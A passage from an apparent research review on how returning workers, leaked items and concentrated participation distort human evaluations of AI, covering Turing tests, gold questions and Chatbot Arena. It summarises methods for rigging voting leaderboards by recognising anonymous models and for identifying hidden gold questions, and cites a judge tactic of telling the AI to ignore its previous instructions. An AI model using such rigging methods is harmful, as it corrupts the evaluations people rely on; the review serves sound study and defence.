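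These findings suggest that returning workers put a human baseline on secret questions at risk if they learn the answers, but that a baseline that gives no feedback may be fairly safe. A Turing test is vulnerable to returning workers even if every conversation is new, because it depends on deception.

Side-by-side voting shares one protection with the 2018 experiments, since each rater judges both systems. A rater who has learned to recognise one system's style can still favour it or mark it down. That would make d differ between the systems, and having the same raters judge both would not remove the difference.

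### Judges who played more than once

Turing tests provide the most direct evidence from AI evaluation, because some let the same judges play repeatedly. Jones and Bergen ran one on a public website (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). Visitors exchanged messages with a partner for up to five minutes, then decided whether the partner was a person or an AI. They could play as often as they liked, but 47% played only once and 88% played fewer than four games.

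The main analysis covered 4,730 games. Judges became more accurate the more they played, whether their partner was an AI or a person (p < 0.001 overall).

One possible explanation is that regular players had simply become suspicious. When no one else was online, the site paired players with one AI after another, so anyone who always answered "AI" would have looked like a good judge. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been AIs, but they acknowledge that some of this bias probably remained.

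As a further check, the table shows how often judges thought each partner was human. The researchers published the rates for first games and for all games, and the rates for later games can be calculated from those. Dragon and November are two sets of instructions for GPT-4 on how to act like a person, and ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Partner | Judge's first game | Judge's later games |
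|---|---|---|
| A person | 63% of 308 | about 68% of 485 |
| GPT-4 with Dragon | 51% of 709 | about 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4 with November | 43% of 87 | about 28% of 359 |
| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | about 24% of 132 |

Regular players recognised people slightly more often. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have mistaken more people for machines. At least some of them had probably learned to tell the two apart, or had been better at it from the start and enjoyed the game enough to keep playing.

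The table also shows that judges had played before in only 17% of Dragon's games, compared with 80% of November's. Over all games, Dragon passed as human 50% of the time and November 31%, a gap of 19 percentage points. In judges' first games, the gap was only 8 points.

By this formula, experienced judges lowered Dragon's pass rate by about 0.17 × 8 = 1.4 points and November's by about 0.80 × 15 = 12 points. On these figures, more than half of Dragon's lead came from having less experienced judges.

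That conclusion is tentative, because November had only 87 first games. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so November and Dragon might have been equally convincing to newcomers, or Dragon might have been ahead by as much as the overall figures suggest. The site also released its AI partners in batches and favoured the ones that were doing well, so the two may have had judges who differed in other ways. Still, the overall pass rates alone would make readers far more confident that Dragon was better than the evidence allows.

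ELIZA did better with experienced judges, although this may be chance because there were so few first games. Some players said it seemed too bad to be a modern AI. If that was the reason, people who had learned what GPT-4 sounds like were easier to fool with ELIZA because it sounded nothing like GPT-4.

In another public game, "Human or Not?", people had two-minute chats and guessed whether their partner was a person or a machine. According to Jones and Bergen, players were right 68% of the time overall, 73% with human partners and 60% with bots. These averages combine all players' games, so they cannot show whether people improved with practice.

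### One game each, or eight

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) removed the problem by letting each of 500 Prolific workers play only once. The researchers adapted the Dragon instructions, and GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of games, close to its 51% in first games on the website. ELIZA passed in 22%, the same as its overall rate on the website. The agreement only roughly supports the earlier figures, because the 2024 players were paid workers rather than volunteers and GPT-4's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 63%.

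In the 2024 Turing test, players who often used chatbots or said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than other players. The frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study did much better, but most had been chosen for their skill, and they were given whole articles to read. The 2024 players had only a five-minute chat with an AI imitating a careless young person. People may therefore learn less about a Turing test from everyday chatbot use than from playing one.

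In Jones and Bergen's 2025 study, each person played eight rounds, four of them as judge. The number of games that judges had completed was significantly related to their accuracy among Prolific workers but not among undergraduates. The researchers tested this and many other characteristics without a prior prediction, and none had a consistent effect in both groups. People also had far less opportunity to improve over four rounds of judging than a regular visitor to the website would have.

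The 2025 design protects comparisons between systems from the effects of familiarity better than the website did, because every judge questioned one AI from each of four groups. As long as the order varies, practice can raise or lower all the scores without favouring one group, unless some systems are easier to learn than others.

Judges could learn from practice which tactics work. In 61% of games in the 2025 study, they made small talk, asking about things like the other person's day. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. In the 2024 study, judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. Better judges may have chosen better questions, so the tactics may not fully explain their accuracy. But a judge who found a tactic that worked could use it as easily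 against a new AI as against the old one.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to return to an AI evaluation. On the Turing-test website, people chose how often to play. The experiments with Vicki assigned people to learn about an AI or not, but tested them in the same sitting. The reflection-test studies followed people across months, but involved no AI. Of these studies, they come closest to a human baseline, but their three puzzles are a poor substitute for a modern benchmark with hundreds of difficult questions. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes only from first-time players, so it cannot show how much repetition would have changed it.

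An experiment could measure the effect directly by comparing returning and new workers on old and new items, with old and new AIs. It would need two sets of test items of similar difficulty and two AI systems, and would have three steps:

1. Recruit people who have never taken the test. Randomly assign half to a first session with one set of items and one AI, and the other half to an unrelated task with the same length and pay.
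2. Invite everyone back two weeks later. Randomly assign each returning worker to the same items or the other set, and to the same AI or the other one. Spread the newcomers to the test evenly over the same combinations.
3. For each combination, subtract the newcomers' average score from the returning workers' average score.

People who accept a second invitation may be more diligent than those who don't, so everyone should be given a first session and both groups should consist of people who came back. The researchers should still check that the two groups returned at similar rates, since a tedious test might discourage more people from returning than the unrelated task would.

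Each set of items and each AI should be familiar to half the returning workers and new to the rest. Otherwise, the effect of an easy set of items could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

The table gives invented results on a 100-point test to show how the experiment would separate the two kinds of leakage.

| Second session | What returning workers can use | Gain over newcomers |
|---|---|---|
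| New items, new AI | Practice with the format | 2 |
| New items, old AI | Practice and the AI's habits | 5 |
| Old items, new AI | Practice and remembered items | 12 |
| Old items, old AI | All three | 14 |

In this example, practice with the format adds 2 points. Knowing the AI's habits adds 5 − 2 = 3 points, and remembering the items adds 12 − 2 = 10. If these effects simply added up, the total gain would be 15 points. The actual gain is 14, perhaps because someone who remembers the answer has less need to know when to trust the AI. Using new items would therefore remove most of the error but not all of it.

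The researchers would need about 500 people to finish both sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation from the AI's habits. For the same chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need about 3,100. The larger version would cost about £16,000 in pay before fees if each session paid £2.25, as in HUMAINE, and 80% of people returned, the rate CloudResearch advertises for its platform. HUMAINE had more than seven times as many participants.

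The result would depend on how closely the first session resembled an ordinary evaluation. If the real test shows people the right answers or pays a bonus for good scores, the experiment should too, since the reflection-test studies suggest that people learn very little from repetition without feedback. An experiment with a two-week gap would also be a poor guide to a laboratory that tests a new version every few days, because its workers have less time to forget.

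## Whether hidden items and hidden identities get out

A requester's list of past participants shows who has taken a test, but not who has heard about it from other workers. Workers who ask a chatbot for help may also pass secret questions to an AI company. Voting sites hide which model wrote each answer, but the style of the answer can reveal it.

### Talk between workers

Mechanical Turk had no chat function, so workers set up their own forums. The researchers who pooled their records from 132 batches of studies surveyed 300 workers. About 26% knew another worker personally, and 28% read forums or blogs about the platform, where discussion was mostly about pay and the reputations of requesters. Only half of these readers, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, had ever seen a discussion of the contents of a social science study. The researchers concluded that talk among workers was a minor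 problem unless the information could earn someone money. They had noticed an exception for attention checks, which workers shared even on forums whose moderators deleted details of tasks.

Edlund, Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Crosstalk*, read the forums directly and found more cause for concern. They analysed 4,338 comments about 278 studies, posted on three sites during one week in January 2015. For 87 of the studies (31%), at least one comment revealed something important, such as the hypothesis. For example, one commenter warned that a study supposedly about gut reactions was really meant to identify racists.

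The two findings are compatible. The 31% is a share of the studies that workers discussed, and nobody counted the studies they ignored. Only 8.5% of the comments contained important details, so a casual reader could easily miss them. When Edlund and colleagues surveyed 253 workers, 36% said they had read about a study's hypotheses on a forum, and 71% said they had read about a study's entry requirements. Leaked entry requirements can also damage an AI evaluation. For example, if a requester wants people who have never used a chatbot, workers who have used one may read about the requirement and lie to qualify.

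*The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016) mapped which workers talked to each other. In August and September 2015, the researchers paid workers $1 to choose a nickname, exchange it with any other workers they knew, and enter the nicknames they received. Of the 10,354 participants, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one contact, and 994 of these belonged to a single connected group. About 90% of the links between workers involved forums.

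The map probably misses many contacts, because it includes only people who made the effort to exchange nicknames. It also leaves out people who read forums without talking to anyone, who can still learn a test's answers there. Of the workers, 59% said they regularly used a forum.

Experienced workers are more likely to be in contact with other workers. Among those with contacts, 55% had been on the platform for more than a year, compared with 46% of those without. Workers with contacts also tended to find the researchers' task sooner. The earlier survey found that the most productive workers were especially likely to read about Mechanical Turk online. A test that fills up within minutes therefore attracts many of the people most likely to pass on its contents or hear about them.

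But concentration also limits how many people see the questions. Suppose that one participant in a hundred would post a test's answers online, and that a laboratory runs the same test ten times with 50 people. If the same 50 people take part every time, the chance that at least one of them would post the answers is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the laboratory recruits 50 new people each time, 500 people see the questions and the chance rises to

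1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Admitting each person only once prevents them from using what they remember, but it exposes a fixed set of questions to many more people.

Asking participants not to discuss a study may reduce leaks. Edlund and colleagues ran a survey with 400 workers and asked half of them, at the end, not to discuss it on forums. Over the next week, eight comments about the survey came from the group that had not been asked, and none from the group that had. The researchers describe this as a fall from 4% to 0%, but they could not tell who had written the comments. If one person wrote all eight, the experiment shows only that one group happened to include a worker who posted about the survey.

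The evidence from students is somewhat stronger. Edlund and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which combined classroom and laboratory measures reduced talk about studies among psychology students to below 1%. *The Prevalence and Prevention of Crosstalk* (2014) found that students passed on details of studies at all five universities it examined, and that laboratory measures alone also reduced this.

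Nearly all this research concerns surveys and psychology experiments, where a worker rarely earns more by knowing the hypothesis. An AI evaluation can give workers a much stronger reason to share answers. GuessWhich, for example, showed everyone the same ten pools of photographs and paid a bonus for finding the right ones.

### Gold questions

Workers have a similar reason to share gold questions, because a requester may refuse to pay someone who gets them wrong. Workers can also easily see the same gold question more than once. Requesters must be sure of the answer to each one, so they often write a small set and reuse it.

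Suppose one question in ten is gold and the requester has 50 gold questions. A worker who answers 100 questions sees about ten gold questions, mostly for the first time. In the earlier picture-description project, the busiest 1% of workers completed an average of 5,455 tasks each. With the same arrangement, each of them would see every gold question about 11 times.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that workers who cooperate can identify the likely gold questions in a job because the set is small. They tested this on data from a commercial platform in a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). Neither randomising the gold questions in various ways nor generating them with a program prevented their identification.

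Workers who knew which questions were probably gold spent more time on those but did not neglect the rest, so the overall quality of their work rose. But people who know they are in an experiment may behave better than people who are trying to finish quickly. If someone answers the gold questions carefully and guesses the others, a perfect gold score would lead the requester to trust the guesses too.

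Researchers have proposed several defences. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes research that used programs to generate gold questions, giving requesters more of them at no extra cost. Results from Checco and colleagues suggest that generating questions this way is not enough by itself. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, with clear answers and the same format as the other questions.

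A set of 100 gold questions can be large enough to avoid repeats. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb that, for tasks such as estimating prices, the number of gold questions a worker sees should be about the square root of the number of answers they give. By that rule, someone who completed 5,455 tasks would need only about 74 gold questions.

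Concentrated work still makes the set of gold questions easy to piece together. If two of these very busy workers each saw a random 74 of the 100 gold questions, together they would have seen about 93. Covering as many would take about 25 workers who had each answered 100 questions, ten of them gold.

### Recognising anonymous models

Voting sites have to hide the names of the models, since people might otherwise vote for a brand. But models differ in how long their answers are and which words they use. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with the developers of Chatbot Arena, tested whether a simple program could tell if a particular model had written an answer. The program was right more than 95% of the time for most of the models tested. Using only the number of words in the answer, it was still right 67% to 78%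 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Identification would be less certain on the site than the 95% figure suggests, because half the answers in the test came from the target model. On the site, which has about 190 models, any one of them appears in only about 1% of contests. In 10,000 contests, a program with a 5% error rate would recognise the model about 95 times and wrongly report it about 495 times.

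The researchers allowed for such mistakes when they simulated an attempt to manipulate the ranking. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Because the manipulator had to wait for the right model to appear, casting those votes took about 45,000 conversations for the second-placed model and 206,000 for the fifth.

A manipulator who can recognise all the models needs far fewer conversations. The site estimates all the models' scores together, so a vote between models B and C can change model A's position. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations with about 1.7 million real votes and found that a few hundred manipulated votes could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised a model by one place, while manipulating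 the votes raised it by 15.

Both groups warned Chatbot Arena in August and September 2024. The operators stated in the first group's paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. They already blocked bots, limited how quickly people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. They then began adding logins and a check that voters were human. Min and colleagues expect daily voting limits to work well against someone who can recognise only one model, since that person needs tens of thousands of conversations. Limits offer less protection when a few hundred votes are enough.

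*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. In a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, adding up to 10,000 manipulated votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and a rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. Combining methods, including entering extra models in the ranking, raised models by up to 45 places. The researchers propose defences against each method and warn that any ranking of this kind is vulnerable if the public can vote, write the prompts or submit models.

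Their main results assume that the manipulator knows which models are competing. In a separate test, they identified more than 80% of models whose weights are public, but about 40–50% of those available only through a company's service. The lower rate is still better than chance, because they were choosing among many models.

All three groups worked with copies of past votes, so none of them tested the live site's defences. Arena now has many more votes, which should make established models harder to move in the ranking, but new models are more exposed because they join it after relatively few votes. The reward for cheating has probably grown too, because a high position is worth more to a developer as people take the ranking more seriously. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's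 *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Voters can also favour a model without intending to cheat. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so regular visitors get the kind of immediate feedback that helped people learn to predict Vicki. Someone who likes a company's products may come to recognise its model and judge its answers more generously. These studies tested only whether programs could identify models, but a voter could easily notice that one model writes longer answers than another.

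A few loyal voters would have little effect in this way, because Arena typically gives each public model the same chance of appearing. With about 300 models on the site, someone who voted 1,000 times would see a particular model about seven times. About 100 such people, all voting for the same model, would be needed to supply the 696 votes in the earlier simulation.

Concentrated voting affects rankings more through what people ask than through leaked model identities. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model rose in the ranking when they added votes from contests in a language it handled well. Voters don't need to know which models are competing for this to happen. If a small group casts a large share of the votes, the ranking will reflect how well models handle that group's languages and subjects, even if everyone votes honestly.

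### Workers who ask a chatbot

A worker who pastes a secret question into a chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. If the company trains on users' conversations, the question may contaminate the training data of the model it was meant to test.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. The estimate came from keystroke records and a program that detected AI-written text. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the platform has closed and chatbots have changed a great deal. The researchers also chose a task that chatbots do well and cautioned that the result might not apply to other kinds of work.

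Sehgal and colleagues surveyed Prolific workers in 2026 and reached the more reassuring conclusion that AI-assisted submissions are rare and highly concentrated. The earlier study used summaries rather than surveys, and the tasks are too different for a comparison to show whether chatbot use has fallen.

The number of questions that leak depends on how the requester divides up the work. Suppose that three people answer each question and that each person has the same chance c of pasting it into a chatbot. The share of questions that reach a chatbot is

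1 − (1 − c)³

If c is 1%, about 3% of the questions leak. At the rates Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for summaries, between 70% and 84% would leak.

When a few workers do most of the work, it is harder to predict how much of the test will leak. A worker who answers a fifth of the questions and uses a chatbot throughout leaks a fifth of the test. If none of the busiest workers pastes questions into a chatbot, almost the whole test may stay secret. A human baseline in which everyone answers every question is the most exposed, because a single person can leak the whole test. If each of 200 participants has a 1% chance of using a chatbot throughout, the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

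Chatbot use also distorts the baseline itself. Suppose that people score 60 on a test without help, a chatbot scores 90, and 10% of participants submit the chatbot's answers. The human average rises to

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 63

If 40% of workers submitted answers from an AI as their own, the human score would be 72, and the AI's measured lead over people would shrink from 30 points to 18. An evaluator would then underestimate the AI's real lead.

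### Models that learn who wrote the questions

A model that has learned the habits of the people who wrote its training data has an advantage if the same people write the test. Geva and colleagues tested this with BERT, an early language model, on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MNLI, the three sets of questions described earlier.

Giving a model the identity of each question's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The writer's identity can therefore help a model choose an answer, perhaps because some writers word right and wrong answers differently.

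The researchers then checked whether the model could identify the writer from the text alone. They trained it to recognise the five most productive writers in each set and measured its success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all of a writer's questions and never attributes anyone else's to that writer. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the main writers of CommonsenseQA, 0.80 for the most productive writer of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the main writers of MNLI. In general, the model was better at recognising people who had written more of the questions.

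The drop of up to 23 points on OpenBookQA, mentioned earlier, comes from a test on questions by unfamiliar writers. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held back the questions of five groups of less productive writers and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on a random selection of questions.

| Set of questions | Change in accuracy with unfamiliar writers, in percentage points |
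|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −12.4 to −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell in all five groups, by an average of about 17 points. The results for CommonsenseQA varied so much between repeated runs that they show no clear pattern.

The researchers also tested whether some writers had simply written harder questions. They held back the questions of one productive writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed in MNLI.

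These figures come from a small model trained on one set of questions at a time, so they may not apply to today's much larger models. The problem could still arise if an AI company hires the same specialists to write both its training examples and its private tests. A high score would then partly reflect patterns the model had learned from those specialists' writing, and the model might do worse with its actual users.

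Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training data and the test. That is harder when a few people do most of the writing. For example, reserving the work of CommonsenseQA's five main writers for training would have left only about 30% of the questions for the test.

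## Worker filters, fresh pools and other remedies

The most direct way to deal with returning workers is to keep a list of everyone who has taken part and exclude them from the next test. This doesn't keep out people who read the answers on a forum, and it leaves fewer eligible workers after each test. Evaluators can also change the hidden items, design the test so that familiarity matters less, or correct for it in the analysis.

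### Exclusion lists

Requesters on Mechanical Turk excluded workers by assigning them labels called qualifications. Amazon's *Tutorial* describes one named "Completed My Survey Already". To assign it, the requester downloaded a spreadsheet of everyone who had worked for them, entered a 1 beside the people to exclude and uploaded the edited file. Workers could see the names of their qualifications, so they could tell from a name like this why they couldn't take the next survey.

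Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?* describes a filter for the same purpose. The requester selects earlier studies, and the platform excludes everyone who took part in them, including people who gave up or ran out of time. Excluding people who didn't finish matters when a test has hidden items. About 17 people probably started GuessWhich without finishing, and most of them would have seen some of the secret photographs.

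Other tools have treated unfinished sessions differently. The standard options in CloudResearch's old toolkit for Mechanical Turk excluded only workers whose submissions the requester had approved. CloudResearch's *Excluding workers* describes a separate "Super Exclude" setting that excluded everyone who had accepted the study. On Respondent, a service that recruits research participants, the filter removes only people the organisation has paid, according to Respondent's *Filtering by past participation*.

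Prolific's filter lists only studies in the requester's current workspace, so a laboratory with several accounts has to copy participants' IDs into a separate blocklist. It also excludes only people who had finished the earlier study before the requester published the new one. If a laboratory publishes test B on Monday while test A is still open, someone who finishes A on Tuesday can take B on Wednesday.

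On Connect, a requester can save a list of participants' IDs and use it to include or exclude them in any later study, as CloudResearch's *Create a Participant Group* explains. But no list can identify the same people on another platform. A laboratory that saved its records can still use old Mechanical Turk IDs to count how many returning workers took part in its published evaluations.

The supply of newcomers is the main limit on excluding past participants. Stewart and colleagues estimated that about 1,900 new workers entered the average laboratory's pool each quarter. A laboratory that had used up its existing pool and readmitted no one could have run about nine studies of 200 people per quarter, and only if every newcomer took part.

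A laboratory's list also omits people who took the same test for someone else. Stewart and colleagues call this a commons dilemma because a laboratory benefits from using a well-known measure but leaves fewer naive workers for everyone else. Laboratories that use the same hidden items on the same platform could share their lists, though they would need to protect participants' privacy.

### Waiting for new workers

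A requester who has no list can wait for the crowd to change. With 26% of workers leaving each quarter, as Stewart and colleagues estimated, the share of the original pool that remains after t quarters is

0.74^t

Half the pool changes in about 7 months, but replacing 90% takes

ln(0.1) / ln(0.74) ≈ 7.6 quarters

or about 23 months. At the slower rate that Difallah and colleagues estimated, it would take more than three and a half years, and the busiest workers may stay longer still.

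Some services exclude past participants for a shorter time. *How to exclude previous respondents from your survey*, a survey company's help page, describes an automatic three-month exclusion for surveys that run repeatedly. Respondent lets organisations choose how many months the exclusion lasts. At Stewart and colleagues' rate, 74% of past participants would still be on the platform after three months, so a break of this length works mainly if people forget what they saw. None of the studies of AI evaluation described earlier measured how quickly they forget.

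Waiting costs no money and may suit a benchmark that runs every two years, but it doesn't help a laboratory that tests a new version every week.

### Limiting the busiest workers

A cap limits how many sessions or answers each person can contribute. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, the 50 or so busiest people made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts. If Anthropic had capped everyone at 100 attempts, and only those people had reached the cap, their share would have fallen to about 39%, but the project would have collected only about 12,800 attempts. Collecting the original number would have taken roughly 1,000 people.

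Capping how much work each person can do reduces the influence of a few workers, but it doesn't ensure that workers are unfamiliar with the system. People learned a good deal about Vicki from 50 examples, so a cap of 100 would not have prevented that.

Requesters can also exclude people who have done a lot of work on the platform. Damer (2016), in *New prescreening filter*, announced a Prolific setting that admits only people who have completed fewer than a chosen number of studies, such as ten. On Mechanical Turk, requesters usually exclude workers who have completed few HITs. Moss and Litman suggest instead excluding those who have completed more than 5,000.

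Approval requirements work against these filters because they favour the workers that the filters remove. By Robinson and colleagues' figures, a requester who required at least 1,000 completed HITs and excluded workers with more than 5,000 would have kept about 16% of the crowd.

As Robinson and colleagues had predicted, dropping the requirements isn't enough to bring in newcomers. When they opened one study to everyone on Mechanical Turk, only seven of about 250 participants had completed fewer than 100 HITs, and about 85% had completed more than 1,000. To recruit inexperienced people, they had to admit only workers with fewer than 50 completed HITs.

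In two experiments about a year apart, they compared these newcomers with workers who met the usual requirements. The table gives the results, with the earlier experiment first.

| | Usual requirements | Fewer than 50 HITs |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had seen the Cognitive Reflection Test | 75% and 85% | 28% and 21% |
| Passed all four attention checks | 81% and 91% | 79% and 79% |
| Average time taken | 12.7 and 12.2 minutes | 17.8 and 18.7 minutes |

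The newcomers' work was nearly as good, and recruiting them took about as long. But they needed 40% to 53% more time to finish, which raises the cost for a requester who pays by the hour. More than a fifth had already seen the reflection test, so having little experience on a platform doesn't guarantee that a worker is new to a test. Robinson and colleagues tested only short surveys and simple experiments, and suggest that experienced workers may be better for long or tedious tasks.

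The filter also changes who takes part. In the first experiment, 48% of the workers who met the usual requirements were Democrats, compared with 31% of the newcomers. A model's position in a preference ranking could change because the political mix of the workers changed, even if nobody had learned anything from earlier sessions.

Robinson and colleagues propose a quota as an alternative, with 30% of places for workers who have completed more than 1,000 HITs and 70% for everyone else. The earlier example, in which 2,000 of 10,000 workers do 80% of the work and each study has 200 participants, shows how effective the quota could be.

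| Recruitment rule | People in both of two studies | Returning share of the eleventh study |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 13 | 46% |
| Exclude the 2,000 busiest | 5 | 22% |
| 30% of places for the 2,000 busiest, 70% for the rest | 4 | 19% |
| Exclude everyone who has taken part before | 0 | 0% |

The quota works slightly better than excluding the busiest workers, because it spreads the places over more people. But neither works nearly as well as an exclusion list, which removes the people who have seen this test and admits experienced workers who haven't.

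### Larger and slower batches

Larger batches reached more workers in Stewart and colleagues' data. By the simple capture-recapture formula, two studies of 200 people each would share about 12 participants if they drew from the pool that the smallest batches reached, and three or four if they drew from the pool that the largest reached. A requester could therefore reduce overlap by posting one large batch instead of many small ones, though the benefit may be smaller than this estimate because the studies in the data also differed in other ways.

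Keeping a study open longer also gives occasional workers time to find it. Robinson and colleagues listed 17,198 people who had completed between 1 and 100 HITs in the previous month, chose 100 at random and opened a study only to them, and 49 started it. Nearly 40% of those who took part did so on the first day and 78% within five days, so a study that fills up in an hour would miss most of them.

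Random invitations also remove the advantage of being quick, because only invited workers can take the places. But the requester needs the IDs of people they have never recruited. TurkPrime had them because it recorded workers across thousands of requesters' studies. A single laboratory usually has IDs only for its own past participants, who are the wrong people to invite.

Researchers can reserve places for inexperienced workers and leave those places open until they fill. This is more likely to work than releasing a study in small batches over a week, which may not help because the quickest workers can take each batch as it appears.

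### Duplicate accounts

An exclusion list fails if the same person comes back with a different account. The researchers who pooled their records from 132 batches thought this was uncommon on Mechanical Turk, partly because a new account had to build up a work history before it qualified for better-paid tasks. In one study they examined, 14 accounts (2.8%) shared an internet address with another account. Personal details suggested that eight of these belonged to separate people who shared a household. The other six may have belonged to two people.

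A requester who banned everyone with a shared address would therefore have excluded more housemates than cheats. CloudResearch says that Connect checks every participant's behaviour and device in every study. A device check can tell apart two people with their own laptops on the same home network, but not two people who share a computer. Useberry recruits through Prolific, and its help page *What measures do you have in place to ensure that the same* describes how Prolific looks for unusual patterns of use and investigates suspicious accounts, but gives no figures for how many duplicates this finds.

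These checks work only within one platform. A worker can have one account on Prolific and another on Connect without breaking any rule, and the two accounts have different IDs, so the requester can only ask whether they have seen the task before. Robinson and colleagues asked this after people had completed the task, which avoids drawing attention to the issue beforehand. If the requester also promises that the answer won't affect payment, workers have less reason to lie.

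### New and rotated items

New secrets are the only remedy in this section that directly protects against answers that workers find on a forum. Writing a new set for every test is expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to draw each set from a larger collection.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues could have done this with GuessWhich. If each player had received ten pools at random from the 80 candidates, instead of the same ten as everyone else, the expected number that a returning worker had seen in one earlier session would have fallen from 10 to

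10 × 10/80 = 1.25

About one returning worker in four would have seen no repeats at all.

In the earlier illustration, four of the 28 players remembered every photograph and improved the mean rank by 0.84. With random pools, they would have improved it by about 0.10. Even if all 28 players had taken part once before, the mean rank would have improved by about 0.73, just short of the 0.76 needed for a significant difference.

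The protection weakens each time a worker returns. Someone who had already played five times would recognise about half the pools in the sixth session. Workers who shared notes would learn the pools faster, since ten players would together have seen about 59 of the 80. An evaluator who split the pools into eight sets of ten and retired each set after use could run eight tests without repeating a pool.

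Random items also make scores noisier. The 70 unused GuessWhich pools would have included some that were too easy or too hard. Suppose the average number of clicks varies between pools with a standard deviation of 2. If the researchers drew one set of ten pools for each version of ALICE, chance would typically shift the gap between the versions by about 0.84 clicks, more than a significant difference. If they drew a separate set for each of the 28 players in each group, the typical shift would be only about 0.16 clicks. They could remove this shift by giving each set to one player from each group.

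Rotation doesn't stop workers from using what they know about how the AI tends to answer. In the Vicki experiments, feedback more than doubled people's accuracy at predicting exact answers, even though the test used new pictures. A worker who has learned that an AI nearly always answers "2" to counting questions can use that knowledge with any photograph. The evaluator would have to change the AI being measured to make that knowledge useless.

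### Random assignment and practice

An evaluator who compares two systems can assign workers to them at random, so that both groups get a similar share of returning workers. Prolific's *Can I run studies simultaneously (concurrently)?* advises requesters who run different conditions at the same time to publish a single study and assign participants to conditions with their own survey software. This also avoids the gap in Prolific's exclusion filter, because there is no second study to exclude anyone from.

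If a laboratory tested one version in March and has a successor ready in June, it would have to test the March version again in June to assign workers to the two versions at random. It would then be comparing two groups from the same crowd, rather than the June crowd with the March one. At GuessWhich's base pay, paying 28 more workers to finish the task would have cost $140.

Chance can still produce uneven groups in a small study. If four of 56 workers have taken part before and the researcher splits the 56 into two equal groups at random, all four will land in the same group about 11% of the time. A researcher who has a list of past participants can prevent this by dividing the returning workers equally between the groups before assigning everyone else.

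Random assignment reduces bias in the comparison between two systems but not in their individual scores, so it doesn't help with a human baseline. Some bias remains in the comparison if one system is easier to learn than the other.

Unscored practice reduces the difference between newcomers and returning workers by giving everyone some experience. Each GuessWhich game took about three minutes and paid 50 cents, so two practice games would have added about six minutes and a dollar per person. The practice pictures would need to differ from the scored ones, or workers would see the scored pictures in advance.

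The choice of practice system also affects what the score measures. Practice with an unrelated AI teaches people the format, so the score still reflects their first encounter with the system under test. If they practise with the system itself, they begin to learn how it tends to behave, and the score reflects use by people with some experience of it. In either case, two practice games won't make a newcomer as skilled as someone who has played 200.

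### Correcting the analysis

Evaluators who admit returning workers should record, for each session, how many times the person has taken part, when, and with which AI and items. Platform records are more reliable than workers' memories. Evaluators can then at least publish newcomers' results separately. On Jones and Bergen's Turing-test website, counting only newcomers more than halved the gap in results between two sets of instructions for GPT-4.

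Leaving out the returning workers wastes data, so a statistician might fit a model to everyone's scores instead. A simple version is

score = AI's average + worker's usual level + b × earlier sessions + chance

The worker's usual level, called a worker effect, accounts for some people being generous raters or good players from the start. The number b is then the gain from each earlier session, which the model subtracts.

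Suppose newcomers score 62 with the old version in March. In June, newcomers score 64 with the new version, while people who also took part in March score 70. If half the June workers are returning, the overall average is 67, and the new version seems to be 5 points better. Among newcomers alone, the improvement is 2 points. The returning workers improved by 8 points, so about 6 of those points came from practice.

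This calculation is possible because some of the people in June were new. If everyone had returned from March, everyone working with the new version would also have had practice, and no statistical model could have separated the two effects. The calculation also assumes that the people who returned were no better than the others to begin with, which the evaluator can check from their March scores.

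Concentrated work causes a separate problem even if nobody learns anything. Two ratings by the same person are usually more alike than two ratings by different people, so the second adds less information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

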